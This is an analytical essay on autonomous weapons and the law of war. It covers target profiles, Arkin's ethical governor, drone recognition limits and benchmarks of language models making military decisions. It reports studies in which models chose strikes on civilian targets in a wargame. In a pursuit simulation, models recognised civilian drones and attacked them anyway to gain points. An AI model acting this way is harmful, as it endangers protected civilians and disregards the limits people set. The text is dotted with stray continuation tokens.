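An attacker may not target a combatant who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Under Article 41, this means someone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is unconscious or too badly wounded or sick to defend himself. He is protected only if he refrains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. Attackers must spare anyone they recognise, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight.

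Article 42 protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress, but not airborne troops. A pilot and a paratrooper may look much the same on the way down, but whether they are protected depends on why they jumped. Once the pilot lands in enemy territory, the enemy must give him a chance to surrender before attacking him, unless he is clearly committing a hostile act.

### Military objectives

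Article 52 classes an object as a military objective only if it meets two conditions, and otherwise as civilian. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature. In the ICRC's other examples, a hill qualifies by location, a hotel by use because troops are staying there, and a bridge by purpose, meaning intended future use, because enemy forces are about to cross it. To classify the bridge, an attacker has to work out what the enemy plans to do.

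Most of these classifications can change quickly. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to take soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. For the truck-hunting drone, a haulier's truck might be a lawful target while it carries ammunition in the morning and a civilian object when it carries families that afternoon. The ICRC concludes that attackers generally can't classify such objects as a group or in advance, because they have to keep checking that the classification is still correct.

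An object's nature is more stable, but the second part of the test still applies. An old tank in a museum has the shape of a military objective, but destroying it would normally offer no military advantage. A profile containing only the tank's shape would not exclude it.

### Aiming, verifying and weighing the harm

An attacker can break the rule of distinction without trying to hit civilians. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. Bombarding part of a town as a single target is also indiscriminate if the area contains several clearly separate military objectives among civilians.

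The ICRC applies this rule to a case very like the truck hunter. In the ICRC's view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against a certain type of troop carrier makes an indiscriminate attack if he could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it as well, or if he doesn't know what else might trigger it. Even if he wants to hit only troop carriers, he has not limited the attack to them.

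Article 57(2)(a)(i) sets out the duty of target verification, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something with special protection, such as an ambulance. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. In the case of the families' truck, nobody has checked the legal status of that particular vehicle.

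Proportionality is a separate question, although the treaty lists disproportionate attacks among the indiscriminate ones. Even if the target is lawful, an attacker must refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The ammunition truck going from the factory to the port is a lawful target, but its civilian driver is not, so the attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. Sari points out that the attacker must verify the target first, because proportionality only becomes relevant once the target is known to be a military objective.

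### Why soldiers may kill one another

The law permits soldiers on both sides to kill each other, but people have long disputed whether they are morally entitled to do so. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued in 1539 that soldiers may never deliberately kill the innocent, because a just war is a response to a wrong and the innocent have done no wrong. He accepted that an army attacking a fortress might kill some of them incidentally. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, whose main work on war appeared in 1625, thought the accepted law between nations let armies kill even women and children with impunity, but he urged commanders to spare them on moral grounds.

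Grotius also wrote at length about just causes for war. But the American philosopher McMahan recounts in *Laws of War* that Grotius noticed peace treaties tended not to name the losing side as the wrongdoer. Over the following centuries, lawyers increasingly judged the conduct of a war separately from who was right to fight it.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the book that did most to revive just-war theory, gives soldiers on both sides an "equal right to kill", whichever side's cause is just. The usual explanation is that soldiers lose their immunity because they threaten one another, whereas civilians threaten nobody. On this view, "innocent" means harmless rather than blameless. A machine applying it would need to identify who was dangerous, but not whose cause was just. That would still be difficult, although weapons and movements would provide some evidence. The view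 also fits the law imperfectly, because the enemy may lawfully kill an army clerk at his desk even though he poses little threat to anyone.

McMahan objects that people don't reason this way outside war. If a murderer's intended victim fights back, the victim becomes a threat to the murderer, but the murderer doesn't gain a right to kill in self-defence. It is hard to see why a Polish man should have lost his right to life by enlisting to resist the Nazi invasion. Some philosophers say that soldiers consent to being attacked when they put on a uniform. McMahan replies that the Polish soldier may wear it to uphold a convention that draws fire away from civilians, without giving the Nazis permission to shoot him.

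In McMahan's own theory, people become liable to attack if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, lists six things that affect a person's liability:

1. How much wrongful harm will probably occur unless somebody harms this person.
2. How much the person contributes to it.
3. Whether the harm is foreseeable, and whether the person contributes intentionally, recklessly or negligently.
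4. Whether the person has an excuse, and how good it is.
5. Whether other people are more responsible.
6. How far harming this person would reduce the expected harm.

A machine applying this list would first need information about which side had a just cause. No sensor can measure that, and any army programming the weapon would presumably enter its own side. The machine would then need much more information about each enemy soldier, such as what he had been told about the war and whether he could have found out that it was unjust.

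Another philosopher, Seth Lazar, argues that the theory faces a dilemma. If a little responsibility is enough for liability, many civilians who voted and paid taxes in a state fighting an unjust war may be liable to attack. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many soldiers on that side are not liable, because they hurt no one or reasonably thought their cause was just. McMahan answers that a single vote or tax payment has a negligible effect on a war, and that killing the voter would do almost nothing to stop it. A soldier who goes armed into a war zone is ready to kill if necessary, so he creates a serious risk even if he never has to fire.

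McMahan accepts that some soldiers on the unjust side are not liable, and that their enemies can rarely tell which ones. He suggests that if roughly 95% were liable, a soldier on the just side might be justified in killing one he knew nothing else about. This is an inference from a group to an individual, much like the one built into a target profile. But McMahan's figure is hypothetical, and his soldier at least knows that the person is an enemy combatant, while the truck hunter has no equivalent information about the truck.

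McMahan does not want his moral theory turned directly into law. For now, he would keep the same rules for both sides and prohibit all intentional attacks on civilians. Most soldiers believe their side is in the right, so both sides would use any permission the law gave only to the just side. He doubts that the immunity of all civilians is grounded in basic morality, because a few may bear heavy responsibility for an unjust war. But he thinks a legal rule allowing attacks on those few would be "disastrous", since armies would abuse it. He hopes that new international institutions will eventually allow law and morality to move closer together.

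Lazar notes in *The Morality and Law of War* that most of Walzer's other critics also support the immunity of non-combatants in practice. Engineers building a weapon to obey the law can therefore leave this dispute unresolved, but they can't use the theory to simplify the law. The rule "attack whoever is dangerous" would permit attacks on some people whom the law protects, such as a hospital guard with a rifle, and exclude others whom it lets an army attack.

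### The facts each code needs

Like the Hebrew sources and unlike modern law, McMahan's theory makes the permission to kill depend in part on the war. The table compares the facts that matter under the Hebrew sources and modern law. In it, "partly" means that a sensor could detect a sign of the fact, such as a uniform or raised hands, but not establish the fact itself.

| Fact | Hebrew sources | Modern law | What the fact concerns | Could a sensor observe it? |
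|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a war and the two people are on opposite sides | Needed, as in Joab's killing of Abner | Needed | Setting | No, though someone could send the weapon this information |
| Whether the war is lawful | Needed | Not needed | Setting | No |
| Membership of the enemy's armed forces | Rarely decisive | Needed | Victim's status | Partly, from a uniform or openly carried weapons |
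| Sex, nation and home town | Needed under Deuteronomy 20 | Not needed | Victim's status | Partly, from appearance and present location |
| Medical or religious role | No general rule | Needed | Victim's status | Partly, from a red cross or similar emblem |
| What the person is doing to harm others | Needed in arguments from self-defence | Needed for civilians | Victim's conduct | Partly, from movements and objects carried |
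| Whom the person's act is meant to help | Disputed, as with men forced to fight | Needed for civilians | Victim's intention, or the act's purpose in the ICRC's terms | No, only inferred from other facts |
| Surrender or capture | No settled rule | Needed | Victim's conduct and status | Partly, from gestures and surroundings |
| Incapacity through wounds or sickness | No general rule | Needed | Victim's status | Partly, from posture and movement |
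| Whether the person had a chance to leave | Needed in some sieges | Civilians who stay keep their protection | Setting | Partly, from whether a road is open |
| What type of object the target is | Needed for trees in a siege | Needed | Setting | Yes, if the type looks distinctive |
| The object's present use | Rarely relevant | Needed | Setting | Partly, from visible activity |
| The object's intended use and military value | Rarely relevant | Needed | Setting | No, because these depend on plans and the wider battle |
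| What the attacker meant to hit, and what he knew about it | Needed under Numbers 35 | Needed | Attacker's intention and knowledge | No, though orders and records may show it |

Parts of Deuteronomy 20 would be easier to automate than Additional Protocol I, because a camera can often show whether someone is a man or a woman, and a map can show which town they are in. But under Deuteronomy's rules, those two facts would be enough to condemn a baker who had never fought. Modern law requires the attacker to decide whether the baker is a member of the armed forces or is taking a direct part in hostilities, and a camera would not show either fact directly.

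## Writing the legal rule as a target description

Before an autonomous weapon can attack "military objectives", somebody has to turn that legal category into a target profile that the weapon's sensors can match. For some targets the profile leaves out very little, but for others it leaves out nearly everything that makes them lawful to attack.

### The four parts of target verification

The four parts that Sari finds in the duty of target verification are a good guide to what a profile has to achieve. They rest on the wording of Additional Protocol I, its drafting history and national military manuals. In the case of the supply truck they would be:

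1. Gathering information. The attacker needs facts about the object and the wider situation, such as the truck's model, its route and which army controls the road.

2. Assessing reliability. The attacker has to judge how far to trust those facts. Denmark's military manual asks for several types of information, preferably independent of one another.

3. Legal characterisation. The attacker decides whether the facts make the truck a military objective. This is the only part that the treaty states expressly.

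4. Individuation. The attacker confirms that the truck in the weapon's path is the one that the other three steps were about.

In a planned NATO strike, some people describe the target and others later identify it. Analysts collect intelligence in a folder, other staff check the sources, and a board takes legal advice and decides whether the target is lawful. They all work on a description, sometimes weeks before the attack. Only the crew that identifies the target just before firing connects that description to an actual object.

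A target profile describes a category, so it can't do the crew's job of identifying a particular object. As Sari points out, an army may know that rocket launchers are military objectives by nature and still not know whether the thing on its sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. International appeals judges insisted on the same point when Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded troops besieging Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The judges rejected his argument and looked at who the targets were in each incident.

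### Matching a radar signal and matching a picture

Sari applies the four parts to two cases based on real Israeli weapons, one of which is the Harpy. According to its manufacturer, a crew programs the Harpy before launch to fly to a set area, where it circles and searches for radar signals. The crew doesn't need to know where any radar is. The Harpy compares each signal with a stored library of known air-defence radars and dives onto the source of any match. If the radar switches off first, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

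The other case is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that uses a camera and learned examples to recognise types of target. In normal use, a pilot picks the type of target and the particular target for each bomb, so most definitions would not count it as an autonomous weapon. But the manufacturer, Rafael, has said users can set a policy on whether the bomb may attack something else if it can't find its assigned target. Sari therefore imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

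| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area; the weapon listens for radar signals | People choose the area; the weapon's camera searches it for vehicles |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares each signal with its library | People set how close a match must be; the weapon compares each vehicle with features it has learned |
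| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide before launch that the chosen types of vehicle are military objectives |
| Individuation | The weapon treats the source of a matching signal as its target and dives at once | The weapon classifies vehicles, ranks those that match, tracks one and confirms the match before striking |

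In both cases people make a legal decision about a whole category, and the weapon applies it to individual objects. The weapons differ most in what they measure. The Harpy detects the signal of an air-defence radar, and sending out that signal is what makes an object an operating air-defence radar. In Sari's view, the Harpy's match is therefore a direct application of the crew's legal decision. The second weapon relies on proxy features, which a sensor can measure and which stand in for a legal fact it cannot measure. For example, the outline of a self-propelled gun is evidence that the object is a gun, but it is not what makes the gun a lawful target.

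The Harpy's match has a gap too, though a smaller one. A signal may identify the type of radar, but the people who compiled the library decided which types to treat as hostile. If both armies bought the same model, the signal alone may not reveal whose radar it is.

Sari notes two further differences. The second weapon has to track its chosen vehicle from detection to impact, or it may strike a different one. And if its software can adjust what it has learned about a type of target, it may change the category that people approved. The ICRC warns that machine learning that alters a weapon's behaviour after activation might make the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

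The ICRC and Sari disagree about how much of this work the law lets a machine do. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks but insists that people determine whether an object is a military objective. Sari doubts that the technical tasks can be separated from the legal ones, because a weapon that matches a signal to its library is also classifying a particular object as a lawful target. On Sari's reading, Article 57 does not reserve that work for people. This is fairly convincing for the Harpy, which applies the crew's decision to a particular radar almost unchanged. It is less convincing for the visual profile, because a weapon is more likely to strike things that no lawyer approved when the link between the proxy and the legal fact is looser.

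### Why better recognition doesn't repair a bad proxy

Suppose 40 trucks of the model in the drone's profile use a road in one day, and 10 of them are carrying military supplies. Software that recognises this model perfectly will match all 40, including the 30 civilian trucks, because the truck model is only a proxy for military use.

Engineers can raise P(match | truck of this model), the probability that the software recognises a truck of this model. The legally relevant probability is P(lawful target | match), the probability that a truck the software has matched is a lawful target. If recognition is perfect, the second probability equals the share of these trucks that are lawful targets, which here is 10/40, or 25%.

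A better camera can't raise that figure, but adding a feature to the profile might, if military trucks have that feature and civilian ones don't. Sending the drone to a road that civilians can't reach would also raise it, without any change to the software. The figure is high for the Harpy because few civilians operate air-defence radars, so nearly everything that fits its description is military.

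Recognition software adds its own errors to those caused by the proxy. But a test that only checks whether the software can identify a truck's model will not detect any of the 30 wrong matches.

### Writing the prohibitions as logic

Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted a separate component to check every proposed strike against explicit rules, rather than relying on the target profile to contain the law. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it can block the attack.

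Arkin's rules are logical statements that are either true or false of the situation. Forbidding constraints come from the law of war or from the mission's rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders about when troops may use force. Obligating constraints come only from the rules of engagement. One in the prototype required the aircraft to attack enemy convoys. The governor allows force only if three conditions hold:

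- the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty (D);
- none of the forbidding constraints (F) is true;
- at least one of the obligating constraints (O) is true.

In symbols, with *n* forbidding and *m* obligating constraints:

permit = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A weapon will therefore hold fire on any kind of target it has no orders to attack, even if no rule forbids the strike. This is stricter than the law of war, which permits soldiers to attack certain people but doesn't oblige them to attack anyone.

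If a strike passes, the governor compares the available weapons and release points to find the combination that does the least harm. It then checks a table of how much harm to civilians is acceptable for targets of different importance, from none at the lowest of five levels to a lot at the highest. Arkin and his colleagues made up these values for the demonstration, so the table shows where a proportionality judgement would go but not how to make one.

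They tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft whose other software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where the aircraft was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

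The cemetery case shows how encoding can alter a rule. The law protects cultural property from attack, but the programmed constraint forbade striking any identified target close to a cultural landmark. The aircraft could not strike a tank parked beside a historic church, even where the law might allow a careful attack. This constraint is stricter than the law, but an engineer could just as easily write one that is too permissive.

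The governor's main weakness is condition D. In the simulation, the governor received identifications of enemy soldiers and convoys from the aircraft's other software. Arkin acknowledged that he was assuming machines would eventually be able to make such identifications accurately in a real war. If they can't, the governor will act on their mistakes. Suppose the drone's software misidentifies the families' truck as an enemy supply truck on an open road. No prohibition applies and the orders are to attack supply trucks, so the governor permits the strike. Adding a rule against attacking civilian vehicles wouldn't help, because some other component would still have to identify the civilian vehicles.

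In the conclusion of his 2007 report, Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

The governor's one advantage is that a lawyer can compare each constraint's plain-language description with the treaty before launch. When the governor blocks a strike, it reports which constraint was responsible. The design also requires two-key permission to change any constraint that encodes the law of war.

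### Learning the profile from examples

To make a learned profile, people collect pictures and label them "self-propelled gun", "lorry" and so on, and the software finds combinations of features that separate one label from another. This produces no written rule to compare with the treaty. The law affects the profile only through the choice of labels, and anyone checking the profile later has to rely mostly on testing the software.

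This works best when the label describes something visible. Suppose someone labels trucks "military use" and "civilian use". Two identical trucks may get different labels because an army requisitioned one of them the day before, which the pictures don't show. The software may still find some pattern, perhaps mud or a canvas cover, but it would be learning what the trucks in that collection happened to look like.

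A governor can be combined with a learned profile, and the two would fail in different ways. The profile might misclassify a lorry as a gun, and the governor might then correctly apply a rule to that wrong description. Neither would show who was using the lorry.

### Giving a language model the rule in words

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and respond to written instructions, seem to offer a way around this problem. Someone could give a model the rule of distinction in ordinary words, along with reports about who requisitioned the truck and when. Published tests have so far mostly treated these models as planners or advisers, and therefore as decision-support systems, but the results are relevant to whether a weapon could use one.

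Language models can pass a written test on the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests them with 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. One question is about what limits an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 95.4%, level with the best of the other models.

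GPT-4o did much worse when it had to act. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) simulated an air war among six fictional countries, all run by the same language model. In each of 14 turns, each country could choose up to three actions, not counting messages, from a menu of 30. Half the menu was strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, with the runs split equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

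| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The models did not have to recognise civilians, because the menu described the refugee camp strike as "causing extensive civilian harm". They still chose civilian strikes in 2.5% of the first four turns and 25.3% of the last five, averaged over all three models.

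However, Drinkall's prompts never mentioned the law of war, although they told each model to treat its decisions as having real consequences for human lives. The simulation therefore did not test a model that had been given the rule. The results show that a model may fail to apply a rule it could recite, which is a different problem from misunderstanding an instruction. The share of runs also makes civilian strikes look more common than they were. If every country used all its moves, a run contained 252 actions, so even LLaMA 3.1 chose civilian strikes less than 2% of the time. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study also did not compare the models with human players.

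Newer models have since replaced all three. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945, including cases with human shields and with military targets next to protected sites. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied at only 31% to 38.5% of these points, which matters because weapons have limited computing power. Newer versions have since replaced the Claude, GPT and Gemini models tested.

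These scores aren't comparable with Drinkall's because the task was different. They also depend on grading by three language models, all of which were among the models tested. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to identify that a rule applied. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

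Li and colleagues also tested how well language models could judge whether a decision was lawful. Using their own legal judgement, five models agreed with human experts in 71.1% of cases. With a checklist written by military lawyers, they agreed in 88.9%, and the share of lawful decisions they wrongly classed as unlawful fell from 20.0% to 6.2%. There were only 27 cases, so a single case changes a model's agreement score by almost four points, but every model did better with the checklist.

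The checklist partly returns to the approach of Arkin's governor. Lawyers break the rule into explicit items, and the model classifies each one as true or false. When the relevant facts are already in writing, this is more useful than a bare prohibition or a learned picture of the target. But a checklist can't establish what is inside a closed truck if the model has only a camera image of the outside.

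### Three targets, from legal definition to sensor

An enemy tank, a requisitioned truck and an enemy fighter in civilian clothes can all be lawful targets. For each, the table gives the legal definition and the corresponding features that a weapon might measure.

| | Enemy tank | Requisitioned truck | Enemy fighter in civilian clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | Military objective by nature | Military objective by use | Combatant, or civilian taking a direct part in hostilities |
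| Facts the attacker needs | It belongs to the enemy, and destroying it offers a military advantage now | The enemy army is using it now, and destroying it offers a military advantage | The person belongs to the enemy's forces, or is doing something that meets the tests for direct participation |
| Measurable features | Shape, size, tracks, gun, engine heat | Model, route, position in a convoy | Rifle shape, movement, companions, location |
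| Where the match breaks | At "enemy" and "advantage" | At "using it now" | At "belongs" and at the purpose of the act |

The tank is the easiest target to describe. Hardly any civilian vehicles have tracks and a large gun, so almost everything that fits the profile is a tank. But the profile may not separate enemy tanks from friendly ones, because both armies may use the same model or one may have captured the other's. A commander could restrict the weapon to tanks east of a river, using location as a proxy for "enemy", but this fails once tanks from either side cross.

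Military advantage is harder to put into the profile, as with the old tank in a museum. Requiring a warm engine would exclude most museum pieces and long-abandoned wrecks, but also a tank waiting in ambush with its engine off, which the law allows an army to attack. A commander might accept missing that tank, because the army would lose an opportunity rather than kill a civilian.

A profile based on appearance doesn't match the legal rule for the requisitioned truck, because the truck looks the same before the army takes it, while soldiers are using it and after its owner gets it back. The profile could also require that the truck has just left an ammunition depot and joined a military convoy. But a contractor's truck collecting rubbish from the depot might fit that description, while an army truck travelling alone would not.

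Reports about the truck might settle the matter if they were recent and agreed with one another. A governor would need someone to convert them into a statement such as "in military use". A language model could read them directly, but it might not handle disagreements between them well. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information in their scenarios with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the quality of its military decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing 40% of the information lowered it only to 0.74. The models they tested tended to pick one account and ignore the contradiction. The score measures tactics, not legal compliance, but a model that handles conflicting reports this way could easily accept an old report that the army still has the truck.

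A person could instead watch soldiers load one truck with ammunition and follow it down the road. That would provide most of the information the profile lacks, but the person would then have selected the drone's target, so the drone would no longer be acting as an autonomous weapon.

A fighter in civilian clothes is even harder to describe, because the law may allow a strike on him either because he belongs to the enemy's forces or because of what he does as a civilian. The shape of a rifle is weak evidence of either. A farmer guarding livestock or a hospital guard may carry a rifle, and a fighter may carry only a telephone, which he uses to direct mortar fire.

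Adding features can narrow the profile without making it correct. A profile might require a rifle, a group of at least four men and a position near the front. Villagers protecting their homes from looters could still match it, while a lone fighter would not. Sari reports that, under the American *Law of War Manual*, being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack. Designers may still be tempted to add age and sex because a camera can estimate them.

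## What recognition software can and cannot tell apart

Even a well-written target profile depends on software that can match it to what the sensor records. On most drones now used over Ukraine, the sensor is a small camera and the software was trained on labelled pictures. This software can usually tell a tank from a person, but there is no good evidence that it can tell a soldier from a civilian. In the two best-known reports of drones killing people without a human pilot choosing the final target, there is no sign that anyone had programmed the drones to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

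### From pixels to a label

An image recogniser goes through roughly four steps:

1. The camera turns the scene into a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour and brightness.

2. The software multiplies small patches of the grid by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. The first rounds pick out simple features such as edges. Later rounds combine these into larger patterns, such as a wheel or a gun barrel.

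3. The software marks the parts of the picture that may contain an object and gives each one a raw score for every label it has, such as "truck" or "person".

4. It converts the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1, and drops any object whose best number falls below a threshold that people have set.

During training, a program sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the software classifies most of the labelled pictures correctly.

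A common formula for the last step turns the raw scores z₁ to zₙ, one for each of *n* labels, into shares of a total:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Software with only three labels might give a vehicle raw scores of 4 for "military truck", 2 for "car" and 1 for "tank". Since e⁴ is about 54.6, e² about 7.4 and e about 2.7, the final score for "military truck" is 54.6/64.7, or about 0.84. The three final scores always add up to 1, even for a combine harvester, which fits none of the labels, so one of its scores might be high. Some recognisers score each label separately, which allows every score to be low, but an unfamiliar object can still score well on the label of something it resembles.

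A score of 0.84 for "military truck" measures how strongly the picture resembles the training pictures with that label, compared with the other labels. It doesn't mean there is an 84% chance that the vehicle is a military truck. Engineers can check whether the software is right in 84% of the cases where it gives this score, and adjust the score if not, but the result only holds for pictures like the ones they tested. Even an adjusted score would concern only the type of truck, not who is using it today.

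The software also can't return a label that nobody gave it. According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, much of the country's visual software relies on free programs such as YOLOv8. The standard version of YOLOv8 has 80 everyday labels, including "person" and "truck" but not "soldier" or "tank". Developers can add labels by supplying their own pictures. This is fairly easy for tanks, which look alike, but much harder for civilians, who have no appearance in common.

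### How much a drone's camera records

Distance limits recognition before the software does anything. Suppose a drone has a camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, which is plausible for a cheap model. An object near the centre of the picture then covers about 320 × (its size ÷ its distance) pixels. Seen from the side, that gives:

| Object | At 500 m | At 100 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
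| Truck, 8 m long | 5 pixels | 26 pixels | 51 pixels |
| Standing person, 1.7 m tall | 1 pixel | 5 pixels | 11 pixels |
| Rifle, 0.9 m long | Under 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 6 pixels |

At 50 metres the truck has a recognisable outline, but the rifle is a line six pixels long and less than one pixel wide, and so is a spade or a crutch. From directly overhead, the camera sees only the person's head and shoulders. A narrower lens or a better sensor would help, but armies don't like to put expensive cameras on drones they use once. The Kyiv Independent mentions a vision module for small attack drones that costs about $70, while the V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone with first-rate cameras, costs about $1 million.

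Reports from the war are broadly consistent with this arithmetic. A Ukrainian developer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that the cameras on first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by live video, could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) puts the recognition range higher, at 1 kilometre on average in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. The CSIS report relies on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who had some reason to be optimistic, but the two accounts may describe different cameras.

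Neither these two figures nor the success rates that manufacturers quote show how often the software gives the wrong label. The maker of the $70 module said that one brigade's drones went from hitting 20% of their targets to hitting 80%. CSIS reports a similar rise, from 10–20% to 70–80%, for drones that steer themselves. In most of these attacks a pilot had already picked the target, so the figures measure whether the drone reached it and count a hit even if it was the wrong truck.

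The false-positive rate, the share of protected people or objects that a system wrongly marks as targets, is the figure that matters for distinction. It would have to be reported with the distance, weather and type of camera, and separately for vehicles, unarmed people and people carrying weapons. Researchers publish error rates on collections of aerial photographs, but the labels are usually categories like "car" and "pedestrian", so even a perfect score would not show whether the software can tell a soldier from a farmer.

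### Civilian and hostile drones in a simulation

One recent experiment used the labels "civilian" and "hostile" for drones, not people. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) simulated a team of four robots defending an area. A language model that can interpret pictures gave the robots orders every three or five simulated seconds. Up to four unidentified objects approached in each game. Each had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, 15% of being a bird and 15% of being a civilian drone, but every game included at least one hostile drone. The model received one still picture of each object the robots detected.

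The language models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash played 80 games each. They ordered at most one attack on a bird in all 240 games. They ordered far more attacks on civilian drones, which have the same four-rotor shape as the hostile ones. Gemini committed a robot to a civilian drone 134 times, more than either of the other models.

That total is not an error rate. If the games were spread evenly between one and four objects, Gemini's games would have included only about 25 civilian drones, so it must have sent robots after the same ones repeatedly. Acharya and colleagues write that the models confused the two kinds of drone in both directions. But every mistake they identify is a civilian drone taken for a hostile one, and all nine sample replies about hostile drones are correct. The instructions may have encouraged mistakes of this kind, since they described most of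 the objects as hostile. The scoring also gave points for captures and listed no penalty for attacking a civilian drone.

In some cases the model recognised the drone correctly and attacked it anyway, so better pictures would not have prevented the attack. Claude described one drone as having civilian markings, then ordered a robot to ram it because this was the most efficient way "to resolve the ambiguity". Gemini wrote that another appeared to be civilian and sent two robots to capture it for the higher score.

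The test was easier than a real one in most respects. The pictures had no blur or sensor noise, and did not depend on distance or viewing angle. The test apparently used only three pictures of each kind of object. All three models were small and have since been overtaken by stronger ones, though a weapon with limited computing power might have to use a small model.

The picture was also enough to show whether a drone was civilian, but in a war it often isn't. CSIS lists the DJI Mavic, a Chinese consumer drone, among the models most used on the Ukrainian battlefield. A recogniser could identify a Mavic perfectly, but that wouldn't show whether a wedding photographer or an artillery spotter was flying it.

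### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

During training, the software learns whatever differences separate one label from another in its pictures, including accidental ones. If most of the tanks stood in muddy fields, mud may raise the score for "tank". The software may then do well on test pictures from the same fields and badly in a snow-covered town, where a tank scores too low or a snowplough too high. More varied pictures reduce the problem, but armies can't photograph every place they may fight in. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine has collected a huge amount of footage since 2022, but mostly from cheap analogue cameras.

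Weather can also interfere with recognition. In a demonstration in western Ukraine, a small attack drone was supposed to find a parked car using pictures taken by a V-BAT. Light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the car. Shadows and trees are a problem for simpler software that locks on to a patch of pixels, because the patch changes when a vehicle drives under a branch. In footage from January 2024, described by the Institute for the Study of War, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

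Sources disagree about how well recognition software handles camouflage. CSIS reports that the software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. It also says camouflaged targets can be difficult to track, and warns that the software needs constant updates as the enemy's methods change. The Institute for the Study of War found no footage of Lancet-3 drones targeting camouflaged objects. Software may well detect a painted tank that a tired soldier would miss, especially if it was trained on pictures of that paint, but the enemy can choose a different paint after seeing what the software detects.

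Clothing is even harder, because a fighter who puts on a civilian jacket removes the best visible evidence of his status. Drone designers have used colour to deal with a related problem. The Institute for the Study of War describes a group of six Russian drones with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Civilians can't all wear an agreed colour, and if they did, fighters could wear it too.

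### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

Most of the recognition software in this war does what soldiers call last-mile targeting. A pilot selects a target on the screen, such as a bunker or a soldier, and the software keeps the drone heading for it after jamming cuts the video link. Because the pilot chose the target, most definitions would not count the drone as an autonomous weapon.

In March 2025, Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukrainian units could already combine recognition and navigation chips so that a drone found and attacked a target by itself. The units didn't allow this because the software produced far too many false positives. In at least one case, it had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, since a person had to confirm every strike. Bondar described this requirement as a safety measure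 more than an ethical one.

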